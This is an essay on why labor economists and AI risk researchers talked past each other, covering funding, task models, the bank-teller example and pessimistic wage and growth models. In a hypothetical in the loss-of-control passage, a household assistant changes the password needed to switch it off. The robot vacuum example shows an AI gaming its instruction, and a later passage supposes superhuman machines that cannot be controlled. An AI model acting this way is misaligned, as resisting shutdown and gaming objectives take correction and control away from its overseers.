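# How labor economists and AI risk researchers came to talk past each other

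## Two research communities and the question between them

Between 2012 and 2024, two groups of researchers wrote about how increasingly capable machines would affect people. Labor economists asked which work machines would take over and what would happen to the pay of the people who had done it. AI risk researchers, a smaller and younger group drawn from philosophy, mathematics and computer science, asked whether people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The groups had different employers, funders and ways of supporting their claims, and they used some of the same words to mean different things. The question between them is whether the debate about jobs distracted people from the problem of control or helped it get attention.

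### Labor economists

Most labor economists worked in university economics departments and business schools. University salaries paid for most of their research, and government and foundation grants paid for much of the rest. They usually circulated a paper first as a draft, often through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization, and then sent it to a refereed journal, which might take years to publish it. *Harms of AI* (2021), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, came out as an NBER working paper. Acemoglu argued that AI's harms come from how companies and governments currently use and develop it, and are not inherent in the technology.

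Among economists, a good paper set out a formal model, stated its assumptions and derived what followed, or used data to isolate an effect, such as the change in hiring at firms that had adopted AI. Economists agreed unusually widely on these standards. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) used citation data to document how insular economics is among the social sciences, and described a profession managed tightly from the top. Paul Krugman, whose comment appears in Bruegel's *The superiority of economists*, likewise saw steep differences in prestige and wide agreement about what good work is. Such agreement makes it easy to judge a paper on the minimum wage, but it may make it harder to publish one about machines that outdo people at everything. Jakub Growiec, an economist who writes about such machines, complains that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and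 that journal editors prefer to play safe. This is one author's complaint, but it is consistent with what Fourcade and colleagues described.

The economists' basic terms are older than modern AI. Substitution occurs when a machine does a task in place of a person, as when a station's ticket machine does the selling that a clerk used to do. Complementarity occurs when a cheaper or better machine raises the value of the human work done alongside it. For example, a builder who buys a faster power saw has more reason to hire a good carpenter. A single invention often does both. Economists work out the balance with the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

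Two more of their ideas, comparative advantage and the principal-agent problem, appear later in arguments about control. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than any other producer would, even if another producer is better at making everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one. The principal-agent problem, familiar to anyone who has hired a contractor, is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do.

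### AI risk researchers

The people who worried about control built most of their own institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, funded mainly by one entrepreneur's donation, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The field was still tiny in August 2015, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation looking for causes to fund, published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed five organizations, three of them too new to have a budget figure. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI had run on about £700,000 in 2013.

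Their money came from a few wealthy donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, for research grants. About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000. Most of the organizations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from its criticism of the field.

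These researchers wrote books and institute reports, posted papers on the preprint server arXiv, and argued on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Many skipped peer review. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked colleagues outside academia why, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and that they did not know how to write machine learning papers. Others told Transformer that journals and conferences were too slow.

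It is harder to say what counted as good work in AI risk research than in economics. In the early years, it was a careful argument about how a machine might go wrong, sometimes with proofs in logic or decision theory. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then recast the worries as five technical problems. Experiments on working systems came to matter more. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found a single community with shared values and methods, which sustained itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites that study for the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

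Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics elsewhere dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy in May 2016, saw fairly little overlap between the staff of the risk organizations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. An economist who asked a computer scientist at the same university about runaway machines would probably have found little interest in the subject.

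AI risk researchers' vocabulary needs more care than the economists', because many of its terms came into use before the things they describe existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which leaves open how the machine works and whether it resembles a mind. Economists use "singularity" for growth that accelerates without limit, while AI writers use it for a runaway rise in machine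 intelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner that is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The owner wants a clean floor, but the robot follows its instruction by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

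Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. For example, a household might let a software assistant manage its bank account and bills, and later find that the assistant has changed the password needed to switch it off, to make sure it can pay every bill on time. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal could put all of humanity in the same position.

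### Why the story starts around 2012

Both debates are older, but three events in 2011 and 2012 gave them their modern form. In late 2011 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published *Race Against the Machine*, a short book arguing that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers and firms could adapt. It brought automation back into general discussion at a time of high unemployment. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15 percent against 26 percent for the runner-up. That result turned much of the AI field toward deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. In the same year a philosopher, an astronomer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

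The mood had changed considerably. Only three years earlier, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in words that Russell and colleagues quote. The panel's members did, however, want more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems.

- **2011:** Brynjolfsson and McAfee publish *Race Against the Machine*.
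- **2012:** Deep learning wins the ImageNet contest; Cambridge gets a center for existential risk.
- **2013:** Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimate how many jobs computers could take over.
- **2014:** Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appear.
- **2015:** AI researchers, economists and risk researchers meet in Puerto Rico; Musk funds research grants.
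- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a major priority.
- **2017:** The NBER holds its first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto.
- **2021:** Acemoglu attacks worry about superintelligence in the *Washington Post*.
- **2022–23:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT; AI scientists and executives sign a statement on extinction risk.
- **2024:** FHI closes on 16 April.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. In its closing statement, the institute wrote that leading AI labs and government agencies now worked on topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department. Few would dispute this, although the institute was not a neutral judge of its own legacy.

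### What "AI risk" meant

An exchange from July 2021 shows how easily the two groups talked past each other. Acemoglu (2021) granted in *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the *Washington Post*, that people should be afraid of AI. Acemoglu wrote that "the labor-market effects of AI may be the most ominous," and also listed the growing power of corporations over workers, biased algorithms in the courts and damage to democratic debate. The article closed by urging readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

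Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among AI risk researchers, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* and filed the op-ed under "luminary in unrelated field discovers AI risk, pronounces it stupid". Acemoglu had just spent a whole column on risks from AI and had found them grave, so the description makes sense only if "AI risk" means superintelligence that escapes control. The op-ed does not contain the phrase "AI risk". Acemoglu thought the danger of AI lay in lost jobs, inequality and misuse by the powerful, and that superintelligence was a distraction from it. Alexander thought the subject was superintelligence and that Acemoglu had changed it. Later in the post, Alexander distinguishes "narrow AI risk" from the long-term kind, so both writers could have used separate terms for the two meanings.

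The two communities were divided by priorities as well as by confusion over words, because some people on the control side had considered jobs and given them lower priority. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey listed "technological disemployment" among concerns it had not examined closely. A year later Karnofsky sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and "other risks", and put automation and inequality in the last group. Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these because they would probably develop gradually enough for society to respond, would do less extreme damage, and were somewhat less neglected, but added that this could easily change. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, covered both concerns in one document, with labor market forecasting first among the short-term priorities and the control of very capable systems among the long-term ones.

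The gap persisted after this period. The paper *Position* (2025) urges AI safety researchers to take up the future of work, arguing that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity at work. In July 2026, a group of leading economists issued a joint statement calling for work on "the economics of transformative AI", using the risk researchers' own term. The passage quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) gave large-scale job displacement as its example of a risk, so the economists did not necessarily share the concern that had produced the term.

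### Crowding out or preparing the ground

Attention to jobs may have reduced the attention, money or standing given to loss of control, a hypothesis called crowding out. Another hypothesis, called preparing the ground, is that the jobs debate gave loss of control an audience, people, institutions or methods it would otherwise have lacked. Both could be true for different years or different audiences.

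Conference programs and acknowledgments record contact between the two communities. Programs show who was in the same room and under what title they spoke. Acknowledgments show who was thanked together. Russell and colleagues thank Brynjolfsson, Osborne and James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey in the same paragraph as Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, which establishes contact in 2015. A list of names doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind or who turned down an invitation.

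Op-eds show which danger a writer chose to present to the public and which one the writer used as a contrast, but they are weaker evidence of what the writer believed. Alexander suspected that Acemoglu's column included superintelligence merely as "a cute framing device" to attract readers. If he was right, the column is better evidence of what economists thought newspaper readers had heard of than of any considered view of control. We also can't learn from an op-ed what its readers would otherwise have worried about.

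Citations are the easiest of the three to count. Fourcade and colleagues used them to measure how insular economics is, and the same method can show whether economists who wrote about AI cited Bostrom, or whether risk researchers cited the task model. But an author may cite a book to dismiss it. The counts also miss a lot, because citation databases cover journals far better than the forums where AI risk researchers did much of their arguing. A low count might mean that economists ignored the argument, or that they read it in a blog post and did not think the post was respectable enough to cite.

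All three records have a harder limit, because both hypotheses are about what would have happened without the jobs debate. The 2015 grants, for example, fit either hypothesis equally well. GiveWell reported that the same call for proposals funded research on aligning advanced AI and research on managing AI's economic impacts. The money for economics could have gone to alignment, in a year when applicants asked for about ten times what Musk had given, which is consistent with crowding out. But the economists were also drawing on a fund run by an institute that existed to reduce existential risk, which is consistent with the other view. Telling the two apart would require cases where attention to jobs rose and attention to control then fell or rose too, or evidence that particular people and funders came to one question through the other.

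## Why most labor economists expected work to survive

In 1900, 41 percent of American workers worked in agriculture. By 2000 only 2 percent did, mostly because machines had taken over the work, yet a larger share of the population had paid jobs than in 1900. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, thought this ought to surprise people, because firms buy tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets to save labor, and these do save it. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) explained why most people had not run out of work, extending an argument from his 2014 paper on what he called Polanyi's paradox.

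Earlier fears of automation had passed. *Time* ran a story on "The Automation Jobless" in 1961, and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on the subject, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Autor largely agreed, but he did not claim that the future must resemble the past, and he conceded that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. His argument depends on how machines and people combine in production, and it holds only under certain conditions.

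### Autor's argument

Autor started with what computers could do. For most of their history, a programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could perform it. Computers therefore took over tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping arithmetic, filing records and repetitive work on a production line. Autor calls such tasks "routine", meaning that someone can write down the rules, not that the work is dull. But people do many things without being able to explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell," and Autor named the resulting limit on automation after him. His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

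This limit left people the work that requires judgment and persuasion, such as management and the professions, and the work that requires dexterity and adaptability, such as cooking, cleaning and home health care. Autor accepted that computers had changed the labor market. Routine tasks were concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, and sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012.

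His central claim is that when machines take over some of the tasks in a piece of work, the remaining tasks usually become more valuable. He illustrates it with the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a product worth $100 takes ten steps, and each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. Raising one worker's success rate from 90 to 99 percent adds about $3.50 to the product's expected value. If machines first raise the other nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement adds about $8.20, so the worker's skill is worth more than twice as much to the employer.

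Automating part of a job does not necessarily raise the worker's pay. To benefit, the worker has to be able to do one of the remaining tasks, and a laborer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. New entrants to an occupation can also keep pay from rising. When house prices rose, so many people became real estate brokers that the average broker earned no more than before. Pay also depends on how much buyers spend on what the workers produce. Households spent a smaller share of their income on food as farming became far more productive, but the share spent on health care has risen as medical technology has improved.

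When an industry shrinks because its product has become cheap, its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, and then motels and fast-food restaurants opened to serve drivers. Autor estimated that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people would not choose to work that little for that income, which suggests that their wants had grown along with their productivity.

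All this assumes that Polanyi's paradox continues to hold, and Autor described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings enough for an inflexible machine to work in them, as Amazon did in warehouses where robots carried whole shelves to human pickers. They can also use machine learning, in which software infers the rules from examples. Nobody has written down exactly what makes something a chair, but a program can learn from thousands of labeled pictures and make a good guess about whether a new one shows a chair. In 2015, Autor judged the results "uncannily accurate at times" but often mediocre. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered a question about American cities with Toronto. Autor concluded that the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense "remain immense".

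The judgment about which tasks would stay with people has held up less well than the rest of the argument, since software now identifies birds and writes persuasive paragraphs. But the point about complementarity requires only that some necessary task remains with people, though machine learning has made it harder to say which one.

### What happened to the bank tellers

Autor's best-known example, the bank teller, came from James Bessen, who taught at Boston University's law school. Frey and Osborne's 2013 Oxford study had put 47 percent of American employment in occupations at high risk of automation. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, replied that a computer can do some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. Cash machines, introduced in the 1970s, had taken over the teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban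 branch went from 20 tellers to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and credit cards. Autor reports that the number of tellers in the country rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

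Bessen's figures imply that, in cities, new branches alone did not quite make up for smaller staffs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 tellers each employ 1,859, about 7 percent fewer. Autor added that deregulation had also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were not the only cause. He also noted that tellers had declined as a share of all workers, and warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic".

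The rise in teller jobs ended at about the time Autor's figures do. In *Tellers*, its profile of the occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 jobs in 2010 and projected 567,300 for 2020, although it already expected online banking to reduce visits to branches. In the August 2026 edition, it counted 339,200 jobs for 2025, 39 percent fewer than in 2010, and projected a further fall of 13 percent by 2035.

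Banks needed fewer tellers mainly because fewer customers needed a branch. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan's *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (2025). They found that banks were most likely to close branches where depositors shopped around for interest rates. Such depositors tend to be comfortable banking by phone, so a bank risks less by closing their branch. In recent years banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the most rate-sensitive areas and less than 2 percent in the least sensitive. The number of tellers fell faster than the number of branches, so the surviving branches probably have smaller staffs too.

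The cash machine had taken over one of the tasks done in a branch and made the others more valuable. Online banking let many customers stop visiting branches, so the teller's personal service was worth little to them. The example supports Autor's mechanism in one occupation for about thirty years. It doesn't show that the effect lasts. The later losses don't refute his larger argument, since former tellers may have found work elsewhere, but they make tellers a poor example for reassuring a particular group of workers. Some economists still use the example. In August 2026, Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, contrasted the tellers' experience with the recurring prediction that jobs are disappearing for good.

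### When automation raises the demand for labor

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist then at Boston University, added these ideas to the task model. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labor. They call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, which increases the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) calls this the productivity effect. The overall result depends on which effect is larger.

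Workers' total pay equals the economy's output multiplied by the labor share. Suppose output is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, so workers receive 60. If firms then automate enough tasks to cut the labor share to 54 percent, output has to rise above about 111 for workers as a group to receive more than before. Total pay rises to 64.8 if automation raises output to 120, but falls to 56.7 if output reaches only 105, even though the economy as a whole is richer.

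In this model, the machines that threaten workers most are the mediocre ones, which *Automation and New Tasks* calls "so-so technologies". Many people outside economics find this surprising. A firm will replace a cashier with a self-checkout machine that is only slightly cheaper, but this saves too little to create much demand for labor elsewhere. A machine that did the same task at a hundredth of the cost would also displace the cashier, but it would leave shoppers with far more money to spend. Within the model, very capable machines can therefore be better for workers than mediocre ones, provided that there are other tasks for people to do.

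Two further effects help workers. Firms invest more when production becomes cheaper, and they improve machines in tasks they have already automated, which displaces nobody. But Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial intelligence, automation and work*, put more weight on the reinstatement effect, their term for the creation of new tasks for people. A century ago nobody designed websites or administered databases. In the model, new tasks raise the demand for labor and always raise the labor share, which automation always lowers. If new tasks lifted the labor share in the example from 54 to 58 percent while output stayed at 105, total pay would be 60.9, slightly more than before any automation.

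The historical evidence is less comforting than the model. Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) likewise connects the fall in the labor share with faster automation and a slowdown in technologies that complement people. In a later survey, Restrepo found wide qualitative support for the task model's implications, including displacement. Economists who use the model to argue that work will survive are therefore relying heavily on new tasks, which are defined in the model as tasks where people have a comparative advantage. The model does not show that such tasks will keep appearing if machines can learn them as quickly as people can.

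### A good that takes two tasks

A small example shows how much depends on the last human task. Suppose making a good takes two tasks, one done by a machine and the other by a person. Each task costs 10, so the good sells for 20. The machine then improves until its task costs 1.

| Situation | First task | Second task | Price of the good | Second task's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 (machine) | 10 (person) | 20 | one half |
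| The machine improves | 1 (machine) | 10 (person) | 11 | ten elevenths |
| A machine can do both tasks | 1 (machine) | 1 (machine) | 2 | one half |

At a price of 11, customers will probably buy more of the good. Each unit still needs a person for the second task, so employers want more workers and can afford to pay them more. If customers were willing to pay 20 before, the person's share could rise as high as 19 without making the good more expensive than it was. Nobody has lost a task, because a machine was already doing the first one. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe this kind of improvement to existing machinery, and it illustrates the optimistic half of Autor's argument.

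Once a machine can do the second task for 1, no employer will pay a person more than 1 for it, so a wage that might have climbed to 19 is capped at 1. The person may still find work at that wage, or another task that pays better. Comparative advantage gives some reason to expect this, but it does not guarantee that the wage would cover the rent. The good now costs only 2, which benefits anyone whose income does not come from the second task. Economists who expected wages to fall were thinking of something like this last row, while the reassuring economists mostly thought the economy would stay in the row above it.

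### Evidence from 19 countries

One occupation or one imaginary good cannot show what happens across a whole economy. Autor and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University studied whole economies in "Robocalypse Now", a paper whose abstract appears in the NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Using data from 19 countries over more than 35 years, they compared how productivity and employment moved together within industries and across entire countries. If productivity growth destroys work, employment should fall as productivity rises in both comparisons.

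Autor and Salomons found that industries tended to employ fewer people as they became more productive, as farming did, but that a country's total employment generally grew as its productivity rose. They explain the difference through spending. Higher productivity in one industry raises incomes, people spend the extra income on the products of other industries, and those industries hire. Their further analysis confirmed that these gains more than offset the job losses in the industry that had become more productive.

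This is probably the best evidence for the reassuring view, because it tests the step that skeptics doubt most, that total employment can grow while an industry sheds jobs. But productivity can rise for many reasons besides automation, including better management, so the study does not isolate the effect of machines. It also found that demand had shifted toward skilled workers, so some people could have lost ground while total employment grew. Many of the new jobs were in services, which employ a disproportionate share of skilled labor. Machines could do little of that work during the years studied. If they could do much of it, displaced workers would lose their main source of new jobs.

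### Furman's worry about too little AI

Some economists worried more about too little automation than too much. In a 2016 speech Jason Furman, then chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that his "biggest worry" about AI was that there would be too little of it. Furman (2017), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...*, based this worry on slow productivity growth. Output per hour in advanced economies had grown by an average of 2.7 percent a year between 1996 and 2006, but by only 1.0 percent a year over the next ten years. The slowdown had reached 35 of 36 countries. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have been rising quickly. Robots had added an estimated 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, and Furman wanted more such gains.

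Slow productivity growth was good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy, but weaker evidence about what AI would do later. In a 2017 NBER paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson thought the most likely explanation was delay. Firms need years to reorganize around a new technology, and in the meantime little of the benefit appears in productivity statistics.

Furman worried that AI might have the same effects as earlier technology, and that people would keep their jobs only by accepting less pay. About 95 percent of Americans who want a job at any given time can find one, but this is partly because wages adjust, and recently they had adjusted downward for people with less education. Americans with only a high school degree earned over 70 percent as much as college graduates in 1975, but just over 50 percent as much by 2016. The next wave of automation seemed likely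 to affect the same group. When Furman's former council sorted Frey and Osborne's estimates by wage, the median probability of automation was 83 percent for occupations paying less than $20 an hour and 4 percent for those paying more than $40.

The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one also fell, from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. The decline was concentrated among men with a high school education or less. Furman attributed it partly to weaker demand for these men's labor, to which automation and globalization may have contributed. He noted that the traditional argument describes where an economy ends up once it has adjusted, and that adjusting can take decades. A teller who loses a job at 50 may reach retirement before the adjustment is complete.

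But Furman did not expect robots to make people unemployable, and he thought centuries of experience supported the traditional argument that they would not. Most other advanced economies had similar technology but smaller declines in men's labor force participation, which suggested that policy mattered. He recommended education, help with job searches, more progressive taxes and stronger collective bargaining, and he opposed replacing existing welfare programs with a universal basic income.

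### What the argument assumes

The reassuring position is strong as long as people still do some necessary tasks. Its defenders based that assumption on the technology of their time, as Autor did with Polanyi's paradox, rather than on economic theory. Bessen acknowledged that others, including the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, expected computers to become smarter than people within a decade or so and then replace workers on a massive scale. "Perhaps they are right," Bessen wrote, "but many computer scientists remain skeptical." That was a fair report of opinion in 2015, but it relied on computer scientists to judge whether people would keep some necessary tasks.

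The position also assumes that machines are inputs with owners. In the task model, a machine has a cost and a level of output, and a firm decides which task to give it. The model doesn't include machines that resist being switched off or pursue something other than their assigned task. Autor kept the assumption of ownership even when he considered machines that make human labor superfluous. He wrote that there would then be vast wealth, and that the difficulty would be to determine "who owns it and how to share it". To AI risk researchers, this takes for granted that people would still be able to decide.

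An argument built on these assumptions can neither support nor refute a claim about control. A bank could employ more tellers than ever while running its accounts on software that nobody can correct. Machines that obeyed every instruction could still push the wage for the second task down to 1. If Autor was right that machines would lack judgment and common sense for a long time, that would be a reason to think loss of control was remote too, but it would come from computer science, not from economists' findings about jobs.

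## Economists who expected lower wages, explosive growth or extinction

Economists never agreed that work would survive. The reassuring argument depends on people keeping some task that production requires. Other economists used the same methods to ask what would happen if machines took over that task, or enough of the work that young and unskilled people do, and they reached much more pessimistic conclusions. Some considered growth far faster than any on record, and by 2023 a few were calculating how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for it. Most of these economists still assumed that people would control the machines.

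### Machines that make each generation poorer

Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University and Laurence Kotlikoff of Boston University were early dissenters. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), they suggested that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago, might have had a point.

In their model everyone lives for two periods. The young have no skills, so they do work that machines can also do. They spend half their wages and invest the rest in their own training and in machines. When they are old, they live on what their skills and machines earn. Better machines therefore lower the income of the young and raise the income of the old. The young then save less and acquire fewer skills. Unskilled work is worth less when there are fewer skilled people to combine it with, so the next generation earns even less.

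In the paper's numerical example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The wage of the young falls at once from 5.10 to 2.53, then to 2.03 for the next generation, and stays there, 60 percent below its original level. Total output jumps from 18.11 to 51.88, but as savings shrink it drops back to 22.66, a quarter more than before the change. Only people who are already old when the machines improve end up much better off. Later generations earn a higher return on their savings, but not enough to make up for the lower wage.

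This happens only if machines are close substitutes for unskilled labor, and skilled labor is hard to replace and earns a large share of income. Sachs and Kotlikoff pointed out that the result is impossible in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula economists often use because it is mathematically convenient. In that formula, a better machine always makes every kind of labor more productive. They attributed economists' dismissal of the Luddites partly to the formula's popularity and partly to the long record of rising wages.

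Their evidence that the process had already begun was suggestive at best. The median income of American men aged 45 to 54 was 4 percent higher than that of men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41 percent higher in 2011. Among women, however, the gap narrowed slightly after 1970. Sachs and Kotlikoff accepted that competition from low-paid workers abroad also contributed. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a later paper in the same line of research, cites the objection of Lawrence Mishel and colleagues that the timing of changes in American jobs since the 1970s does not fit an explanation based on robots.

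The follow-up papers made the prediction less uniformly bleak. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that for some parameter values, a small improvement in robots hurts later generations but a large one helps them. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly found that mediocre machines are worse for workers than excellent ones. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues showed how machines could impoverish the people who buy what the machines make, and warned that a blunt remedy, such as forcing companies to publish their technology, could make things worse.

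Sachs and Kotlikoff proposed that the government transfer some of the older generation's windfall to the young. In their example, this makes every generation better off than it was before the machines improved. Their model doesn't include the possibility that people lose control of the machines. A machine earns income for whoever saved up to buy it, and the government can always tax that income.

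### Where the 47 percent came from

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine learning researcher, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, and their figure became the most famous number in the debate. They and a group of AI researchers first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. A machine learning algorithm then compared these judgments with a government database of what each occupation requires, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. It used the pattern it found to assign a probability of automation to each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70 percent as high-risk, and these employed 47 percent of workers.

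They estimated what would become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. Many people read the figure as a forecast of how many jobs would disappear, but that would also depend on wages, the price of machines and the creation of new work.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made the most influential criticism in a 2016 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Like Bessen, they objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. They used a survey of what individual workers did on the job, and found that many people in occupations rated high-risk spent part of their time on things machines did badly, such as dealing with other people. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk. But they started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their lower figure is not an independent check on what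 machines would be able to do. If the experts had underestimated machines, both figures would be too low.

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the gains from digital technology "bounty" and the widening economic gaps between people "spread". They expected the bounty to be enormous, but they worried about the pay of workers with ordinary skills because they saw no economic law that guaranteed those workers a share. They recommended better schools and more support for new businesses, and for the longer term a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose earnings fall below a set level. Neither their argument about wages nor the Oxford estimate involves loss of control.

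### A race for land and energy

Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, took the pessimistic argument much further in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They analyzed a machine that can replace a worker perfectly. In the short run, each additional machine shifts some income from workers to the owners of existing capital. In the long run, firms can build as much machine labor as they want, so labor is no longer scarce. Something else, such as land, then limits growth, and its owners collect the gains.

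Workers could still benefit, because a government can tax land without reducing its supply and give them the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz also answered the objection that such transfers interfere with the market. They argued that people would have insured themselves against machines that lower wages if they could have bought the insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. Nobody sold that insurance, so the transfers provide the compensation that a complete market would have provided.

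In their closing pages, they turned to superhuman AI. They acknowledged in a footnote that AI safety researchers feared it could wipe out humanity, but assumed that the social and economic system would survive. They then asked what would follow if people "do not or cannot assert ownership rights" over the machines. They wrote that once the gap in intelligence is large enough, people may be no more able to control machines than a two-year-old is to enforce property rights against adults.

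The rest of the argument is based on Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that populations grow to the limit of the resources that support them. Both people and machines need resources to survive and multiply. Machines keep getting cheaper to make, since the computing power a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two years, while the food and housing needed to raise a child have changed little. At first people benefit, because the machines produce a lot and mostly need things like silicon. Later, the machines' demand for land and energy raises prices beyond what most people can pay. The human population can then fall without anyone starving, if more and more people decide they cannot afford children.

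Korinek and Stiglitz suggested forbidding people to sell their land and energy rights to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They added that this would work only if the machines did not use their powers to cancel those rights. They therefore started by assuming loss of control, without explaining how it would happen or how likely it is. Oddly, the machines in their scenario are too powerful for anyone to own but still buy land at the market price.

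### When growth could run away

Growth theorists asked how fast income could rise, while the wage pessimists were mostly concerned with how it would be divided. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, first circulated a paper in 2015 on whether the economy was approaching a singularity, and published it in 2021.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains the first step of Nordhaus's reasoning. Investment alone cannot normally keep an economy growing, because extra machines are little use without people to work with them. If machines can replace people easily enough, this limit disappears. Output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate equals the share of output saved multiplied by the output per unit of capital. If people save 20 percent, and $100 of machinery produces $50 of output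 a year, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. If the machines also keep improving, growth keeps accelerating.

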